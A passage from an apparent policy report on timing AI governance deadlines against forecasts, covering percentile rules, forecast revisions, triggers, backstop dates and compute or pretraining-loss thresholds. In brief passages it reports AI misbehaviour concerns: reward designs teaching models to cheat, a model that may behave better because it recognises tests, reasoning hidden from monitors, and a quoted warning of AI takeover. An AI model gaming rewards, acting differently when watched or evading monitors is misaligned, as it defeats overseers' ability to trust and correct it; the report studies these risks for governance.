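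The result depends on the multipliers, which are weakly supported. They come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and the essay acknowledges that they may be totally wrong. Without them, the arguments for weighting by decisions mostly favour later dates than the capability forecast does. Later dates seem right for rules on how people share power or wealth after AI has transformed the economy, but wrong for safeguards that have to be in place before a dangerous system exists.

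### Hedging without betting

Ord begins by warning against two mistakes. One is using uncertainty as an excuse to believe whichever date is most convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal because the experts also think it may well not erupt. Under the single-loss rule, with h at 20%, the mayor is right to do nothing only if a year of precautions would cost more than a fifth of what an eruption would destroy.

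The other mistake is to wait until the uncertainty is resolved. Ord thinks it probably won't be resolved until the events are already happening, when only crude responses will be possible.

Ord therefore wants governments to prepare more for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, and thinks they do too little of this. But Ord suspects that AI safety specialists may have gone further, betting on an early date and neglecting work that needs five years or more. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord reckoned that the chance of AI overtaking a five-year project might cut the project's expected value by 20%, or even by half. A project that would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternatives would still do five times as much after losing half.

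Ord also distinguishes a bad decision from one people would regret. Someone who spends years on a treaty that events make obsolete may feel foolish, but the work could still have been the best choice given what they knew. The same applies to officials who are ready too early. The *a* and *b* in the percentile rule should therefore measure harm and expense, not embarrassment.

Ord thinks individuals don't each have to prepare for every possible date, as long as somebody prepares for each one. A government would then have some measures due in 2028 and others that might not be useful until 2040. If the capabilities arrived late, the world would also have changed. By 2035 there could be new leading companies, a strong Chinese chip industry and high unemployment, and a rule designed around the companies and chips of 2026 might have lost most of its value. This makes acting early riskier, but officials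 can reduce the risk by writing rules that don't depend on such details.

### Where the rule is weak

The main weakness of this method is that nobody agrees how much worse lateness is than earliness. A ratio of 1, meaning they are equally bad, puts the deadline at the median, while a ratio of 19 puts it at the 5th percentile, five years earlier in the invented forecast. Arguing about the ratio openly still helps, because any date set against a forecast implies one. Plan A's 2029 agreement, set about a year before a median arrival in early 2030, implies that lateness is only slightly worse than earliness. Plan A clearly doesn't take that view, and its date comes from the election calendar.

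Sarma and colleagues compare the risks of preparing too late and too early. If AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the result could be chaotic regulation and dangerous systems without safeguards. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, governments will have paid early for expertise and test facilities that are useful anyway. But premature or badly designed rules can favour large companies over startups, obstruct open-source developers and hold back defensive uses of AI. These harms are hard to count, because no one can list the inventions that researchers never attempted. The argument that acting late is worse than acting early could, if taken to extremes, justify almost any precaution.

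We can't infer from the low cost of test facilities that a pause or a licensing law would also be inexpensive. If another year of drafting would remove serious mistakes from a measure, the best date is later than the one given by b ÷ (a + b), because the percentile rule leaves out this benefit of waiting.

Each additional year of delay may also do more harm than the last, which would favor an earlier deadline. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that losses from delay often multiply, because a failure in one connected system spreads to others, while losses from acting early often just add up. Suppose a year early counts as a loss of 1, the first year late as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 12. In the invented forecast, the best date moves from mid-2030 to mid-2029, or from the 25th percentile to the 15th. The argument is strongest for AI in critical infrastructure,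 where failures do spread. It is much less clear that the losses from a late reporting duty would grow this way.

For a pause, even the benefit of extra time is unknown. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay AI by at most 12 months, so that a rival can't take the lead. At full speed, the company in the model needs 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to top-expert AI, so the regulator has 30 months in all. Keeping the final system under the cap requires halving its danger almost six times, which takes about 17 months if all of the company's computing power goes to safety research. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could keep both promises, and Gan notes that nobody has measured this productivity in terms of risk.

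The model also shows that the loss from being early needn't rise steadily. A delay of up to 12 months deprives customers of some services, but a longer one may lose the lead. In the worst case it can handle, one of Gan's policies cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8% and gives up 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The percentile rule needs a way to convert between the reduction in risk and the lost value, which Gan doesn't provide. Most of the inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the results illustrate the trade-off rather than measure it.

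The earliest percentiles also have the least evidence behind them. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues' rule works without adjustment only if the forecast is reliable, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Weather services can check this against thousands of past days and correct for errors. AI forecasters can't, because they are predicting a single event. If the 10th-percentile date passes without the capability arriving, that shows almost nothing, because the forecast gave that outcome a 90% chance. Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of specific timeline predictions as low, citing the predictions' lack of a track record and sensitivity to assumptions, but they rate the robustness of the general shift towards earlier dates as high.

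In the one recent check, METR's assessment of Anthropic implied a speed-up to which the AI Futures Project's August forecasts had given a very low probability. This suggests that the early tail of those forecasts was unreliable, but it is a single result based on a tentative estimate.

Forecasters nevertheless disagree less about early percentiles, at least when measured in years. Kokotajlo's median in the March distribution was 2030 and Ord's was 2038, while their 10th percentiles were 2027 and about 2029. The comparison is rough because their definitions differ, but a planner who aims at the 10th percentile loses less by trusting the wrong forecaster. For measures with long lead times, the gap between the two 10th percentiles hardly matters, because the work can't be finished by either date.

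The people who choose a deadline also rarely bear all its costs. Suppose readiness costs 1 a year and being unready when the capability arrives would cost society 50, so the measure is worthwhile once the yearly chance of arrival reaches 2%. A company that pays the full cost of readiness but would suffer only a tenth of the damage won't act until the chance reaches 20%, which never happens in the invented forecast. A campaign group that pays nothing for readiness has no reason to wait. Sarma and colleagues add that the harm from failing to prepare is vivid and easy to blame on someone, while the harm from premature rules is spread thinly, so officials who fear blame may tend to act too early.

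Estimates of a delay's effects can be one-sided. When the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, the Commission estimated what businesses would save, but it skipped the separate impact assessment that might have estimated the harm to people judged by unregulated hiring software in the meantime.

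## How far should a schedule move when the forecast moves?

A deadline set at a percentile of a forecast may no longer match that percentile after forecasters publish an update. Kokotajlo's median for top-expert AI moved later in December 2025, then earlier in April, August and November 2026. Whether a deadline should move with the forecast depends on what kind of change each update was.

### Slides, stretches and new definitions

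Sometimes every percentile of a forecast moves by the same amount. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks. If every company delayed by six weeks and nothing else changed, the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile would all become six weeks later.

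When forecasters change their estimate of how fast AI is progressing, the distribution stretches or shrinks, so later percentiles move further than earlier ones. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo applied their finding that AI was progressing at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027* to the scenario's jump from full coding automation to superintelligence, which it places within 2027. At that pace, the jump would take about 18 months instead of 12 and run from late 2027 to mid-2029. It would start almost a year later than in the scenario and end a year and a half later.

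A forecast date can also move because forecasters have redefined the threshold or the conditions they assume, even though nobody has learned anything about the speed of AI. By the medians from August's speed-up method, a legislature that swapped the Automated Coder for the Superhuman AI Researcher would appear to gain 13 months. The AI Futures Project made this kind of change in August, when it decided to state all its dates at full speed. Before calculating how far to move a deadline, a planner should ask for the old and new forecasts of the same threshold under the same assumptions.

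### A forecast that shortens by 30%

Suppose the 10th percentile for a capability's arrival is two years away and the median is five years away. Forecasters then shorten all their estimates by 30%. The measure officials want takes three years to put in place.

| | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival in the old forecast | 2 years away | 5 years away |
| Arrival in the new forecast | 1.4 years away | 3.5 years away |
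| Movement | 0.6 years | 1.5 years |
| Latest start, old forecast | 1 year ago | 2 years away |
| Latest start, new forecast | 1.6 years ago | 6 months away |

The forecast shortened by 30%, but the time officials could wait before starting on the median shrank by 75%, because the lead time stayed the same. In general,

time left before the latest start = (new forecast ÷ old forecast) × old arrival − lead time

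and this reaches zero for the median when the forecast has shortened by 40%.

Deadlines set at an early percentile move less when the forecast changes, but they leave less slack. A measure that officials start today would be finished two years before the old median but a year after the old 10th percentile. The revision cuts the slack before the median to six months. Officials aiming at the 10th percentile should have started already under both forecasts, so the revision doesn't change what they do next.

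The advantage in stability disappears when a forecast slides. If every date comes forward by one year, both deadlines move by a year.

### Replaying the updates of 2025 and 2026

The real forecasts moved later before they moved earlier, which is awkward for anyone who adjusts a plan after every change. Suppose officials in April 2025 had adopted a measure with a three-year lead time, aiming to have it ready by Kokotajlo's median date for top-expert AI, which was then 2028. The table uses mid-2028 for that date. For November 2026, it uses 50%, the middle of the group's 35–65% range for the chance of arrival before 2028, which puts the median at about the end of 2027.

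| Update | Median | Work left | Start or restart by | A plan that follows every update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Mid-2028 | 3 years | Mid-2025 | Starts in mid-2025 |
| December 2025 | End of 2030 | 2.5 years | Mid-2028 | Stops |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | 2.5 years | End of 2026 | Stays stopped |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | 2.5 years | May 2026 | Restarts, three months late |
| November 2026 | About the end of 2027 | 2.25 years | Autumn 2025 | Continues, over a year late |

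Officials who followed every update would have finished in February 2029, about seven and a half months later than the mid-2028 finish they would have had by ignoring the updates. Both dates fall after the new median, but a measure that is six months late does much more good than one that is 14 months late.

Officials aiming at the 10th percentile wouldn't have stopped. In the forecast Ord described in March 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th percentile was the end of 2027, which left too little time to finish the remaining work.

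The result is worse for a slow measure tied to Lifland's dates. With a five-year lead time, Lifland's April 2025 median of 2031 meant starting in 2026. The July and November 2025 updates moved the start to 2028 and then 2030, and the April 2026 update brought it back only to mid-2028. A planner following these updates would have done nothing until November 2026. If Lifland's own chance was near the middle of the group's range, the planner would then have learned that the latest start date had passed almost four years earlier.

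### When to leave the date alone

One remedy is for officials to set a band and change the date only when the forecast has moved by more than that amount since they last fixed it. With a band of three years, the plan based on Kokotajlo's median would never have stopped, since that median was never more than two and a half years from its starting point. With a band of two years, the December revision would have changed the date. A planner following Lifland would have postponed the work even with the wider band, because Lifland's median moved four years later during 2025. Whether a band looks right in hindsight therefore depends heavily on which forecaster the planner trusted.

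Officials could bring a date forward as soon as the forecast moves earlier, but postpone it only after the forecast has stayed later for a full year. That rule makes sense if being late does more harm than being early. Under it, the plan based on Kokotajlo's dates would not have been postponed, because the later dates lasted less than a year, but one based on Lifland's would have been, because his dates stayed later than the April 2025 date for more than a year.

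Officials can also ask whether a revision changes anything they would do this year. In November, for example, forecasters disagreed. Tadepalli thinks people moved their dates too quickly, partly because a likely cause of the acceleration at Anthropic is growth in computing power for experiments, which METR's estimate may have underrated. But the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that AIs might take over within six to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz's round-up of forecasts. The dispute hardly matters for a measure that takes three years, because even Kokotajlo's August median of November 2028 required an immediate start. For a measure that takes one year, officials could wait until November 2027 by the August median, but should begin now by the November forecast.

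### When the rule itself delays the arrival

A deadline should fall before the date a capability would arrive if nobody intervened. Once a rule starts to work, however, the capability arrives later, and forecasters who account for the rule will publish a later date.

Suppose the median forecast at full speed is the end of 2028, and a legislature limits training from the end of 2027 to leave a year of slack. The limit delays the capability by two years, so an unconditional forecast now gives the end of 2030. If legislators reset the limit using that forecast, they will postpone it to the end of 2029. Without the limit, the capability arrives at the end of 2028, a year before the rule takes effect. They should have subtracted the two-year delay from the new forecast before using it.

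Nobody can observe that delay directly. Nobody can infer it from companies' own figures either, because a slowdown would change those too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. It also says Anthropic would expect these figures to shift if companies coordinated a slowdown.

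Regulation could greatly distort the trends that forecasters extend. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes ways to moderate when companies develop AI above a given level of capability. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those a company keeps for itself. Regulators could enforce this by making companies use all their computing power to run finished models. Measured progress would then level off, but companies would keep buying chips, so fast progress could resume soon after the pause ended. A forecaster who extended the flat trend would predict a date that was much too late.

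If the deadline year ends without the capability arriving, that doesn't show that the deadline was wrong. Suppose someone gives even odds to two views: the forecast is sound, or the capability is decades away. The deadline is at the forecast's median, and the capability hasn't arrived by the end of that year. If nobody intervened, this outcome had a 50% chance under the first view and was almost certain under the second, so the odds move to two to one for the second view. If a rule was holding development back, the outcome was expected under both views, so the odds stay even. With a deadline at the 10th percentile, the odds move only to ten to nine, even without a rule.

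A forecast's percentiles also move later when time passes without the capability arriving, even if forecasters learn nothing else. In the invented forecast, the 10th percentile is the end of 2028. If the capability hasn't arrived by then, the new 10th percentile is late November 2029, and if it hasn't arrived by that date either, the next is August 2030. Officials who move a measure to the new 10th percentile at every review will never reach the deadline. They can avoid this by checking the chance that the capability will arrive during the measure's lead time. At the end of 2028, the chance of arrival within the next year is 11%, so officials should start a measure that takes a year, and then keep its date.

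### Four ways to write a deadline into a rule

A legislature can fix a date, review the date at set times, replace it with a trigger, or combine a trigger with a backstop date. The next table uses the earlier forecast, which has a median five years away. Legislators first set the rule for year 4 to leave a year of slack, and then the forecast changes by 30%.

| Design | Forecast 30% shorter (median 3.5 years) | Forecast 30% longer (median 6.5 years) |
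|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The rule comes half a year after the median | Slack grows to 2.5 years |
| Date with a yearly review | The date moves to year 2.5, but only at the next review | The date moves to year 5.5 if the reviewers accept the change |
| Trigger | No new decision; the trigger probably trips sooner | No new decision; the trigger probably trips later |
| Trigger with a backstop date | As for the trigger, with the backstop half a year after the median | As for the trigger, but the rule starts by year 4 anyway |

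A fixed date gives companies the most certainty but puts the risk of a wrong forecast on the public. Reviews let legislators correct the date, though each one is also a chance to lobby for postponement. Legislators could make postponement harder by requiring a vote for it, and still let a regulator bring the date forward.

Reviews and triggers can change only the last step, when a rule takes effect. If drafting the law, passing it and staffing a regulator take three years, moving the deadline up to year 2.5 won't speed up that work. Until the law is passed and inspectors are trained, a trigger can only prompt debate in parliament.

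### What should a trigger measure?

AI companies already use triggers in "if-then" commitments, which are promises to adopt a safeguard if a model reaches a certain capability. According to a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. One such capability is helping people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. To test for it, researchers can ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare their success.

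Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a commitment of this kind. An early proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would have had all leading developers pause certain kinds of research and development if evaluators found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

The commitments are weakest where the capability is AI research itself. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the sample size, questions and framing of the staff survey Anthropic had relied on. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. A trigger at full automation would miss that acceleration.

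Legislators have mostly preferred measurable thresholds. California's and New York's laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using such a threshold as a first filter to find models that deserve closer scrutiny, and argued that regulators should update it and combine it with other measures. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that companies were finding ways to improve models other than making them larger, which weakened the assumption behind such laws.

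Anthropic disclosed in December that it trained most of this year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the current threshold now misses them. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has been asking since June to lower the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁵. Algorithms keep improving, so that number would need revising as well.

### Kaplan's case against a single measure

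On 22 November Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed using pretraining loss as a common yardstick. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a large model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower figure is better. Companies could adopt common limits on loss, among other measurements, and each could promise not to go below a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. Such a limit needs no forecast, because a company could pass it on reaching the safety milestone rather than on a set date.

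Loss has advantages for this purpose because it doesn't max out as ordinary benchmarks do, and companies can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, which competitors could use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called loss a good candidate for one such measure but pointed out that scores are hard to compare between companies because they use different training data and split text into units differently.

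Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's losses in return, but gave three objections to using loss as a limit. One is that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table shows the losses of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

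| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also expects companies to game the limit. They could change the last stage of pretraining so that the loss looks worse while the finished model is just as good. But to lower a score on a broad capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie.

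The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated audits of four models from the same generation, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 to 2.67. This evidence is preliminary, since the best-behaved model was also the best at recognising tests and may have behaved better for that reason. OpenAI worries about the opposite danger, that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning that the people monitoring them cannot see.

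Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. Several measures are harder to game than one, but regulators would have to decide what to do when the measures conflict. A deeper problem, Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, is that no measure of AI capability has even units, as a thermometer does, so five points on an index may represent a small improvement in one place and a large one in another. That rules out the simplest version of a band, in which a regulator reacts to any jump above a set number of points.

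### The time between crossing and detection

Even a good measure takes time to collect. Outsiders usually test released models, and companies have better ones internally. On Anthropic's index, an internal model from September scored 181.8, while the strongest model the company was selling in early December scored 179.4.

Access doesn't remove the delay. METR had high access for its assessment of Anthropic's pace in October, but reported in November that both its researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. METR's researchers wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times the historical pace, and Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is twice the historical pace. An outside regulator with a trigger at that threshold couldn't have said in November whether the company had crossed it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues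 (2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measurement is also getting harder.

The remedy is to put the trigger well below the dangerous level. If a quantity such as coding speed-up grows at a steady rate, the right level follows from the same doubling formula that forecasters use:

trigger level = 1 + (dangerous level − 1) ÷ 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

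The delay is the time to detect the crossing plus the time to bring the rule into force. In August, Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an Automated Coder at a speed-up of 20.

| Delay from crossing to rule | Trigger level |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 13.5 |
| 9 months | 6.5 |
| 15 months | 3.4 |
| 21 months | 2.0 |

A rule that needs 21 months of lead time would have had to be triggered in August, and a slower one earlier. Triggers therefore have the same lead-time problem as dates, although they don't require anyone to know the year. The trigger level depends on the growth rate, so a revised doubling time should move it, just as a revised forecast moves a deadline.

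Two practical steps would shorten the delay. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access like that of employees, so the evaluators could test models before release. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Kaplan would combine his measures with a proposal from Amodei, under which a company would wait after training a new internal model before using it to develop stronger AI. The wait would give evaluators time to detect a crossing before the new model speeds up the next crossing.

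Evaluators will still have to make judgement calls, so they need a rule for doubtful cases. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, faced a similar problem in deciding which uses of computing power a slowdown should restrict. They would rather restrict some harmless work than let through work that speeds up AI, because companies will relabel their projects to escape the limit. A trigger designed on the same principle would sometimes activate too early, which is easier to defend for a reporting duty than for a pause.

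### Adding a backstop date

A backstop date covers the cases a trigger misses. In the invented forecast, the capability has a 32% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2045 or not at all. Suppose a trigger would bring the rule into force in time for 70% of arrivals.

| Design | Chance that the capability arrives before the rule |
|---|---|
| Fixed date, end of 2030 | 32% |
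| Trigger alone | 27% |
| Trigger, with the end of 2030 as a backstop | About 10% |

The combined version is late only if the capability arrives before 2031 and the trigger misses it, a chance of about 10% (30% of 32%). That estimate is probably too optimistic, because very fast arrivals are more likely to come early and are harder to detect. If the trigger caught only 40% of the arrivals before 2031, the chance of being late would be 19%, still better than either design alone.

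The readiness condition that EU lawmakers rejected also had a backstop, but the condition's trigger depended on technical standards, so a sudden advance in AI would not have affected it.

A backstop deadline is also based on a forecast, so legislators still have to choose a percentile for it and decide when to move it. They can move it less often than a deadline that has no trigger, because the trigger should catch some of the early arrivals that a shorter forecast makes more likely. But after a revision like November's, a backstop at the end of 2030 would fall about three years after the median forecast for top-expert AI, and the rule would depend almost entirely on the trigger until legislators chose an earlier date.
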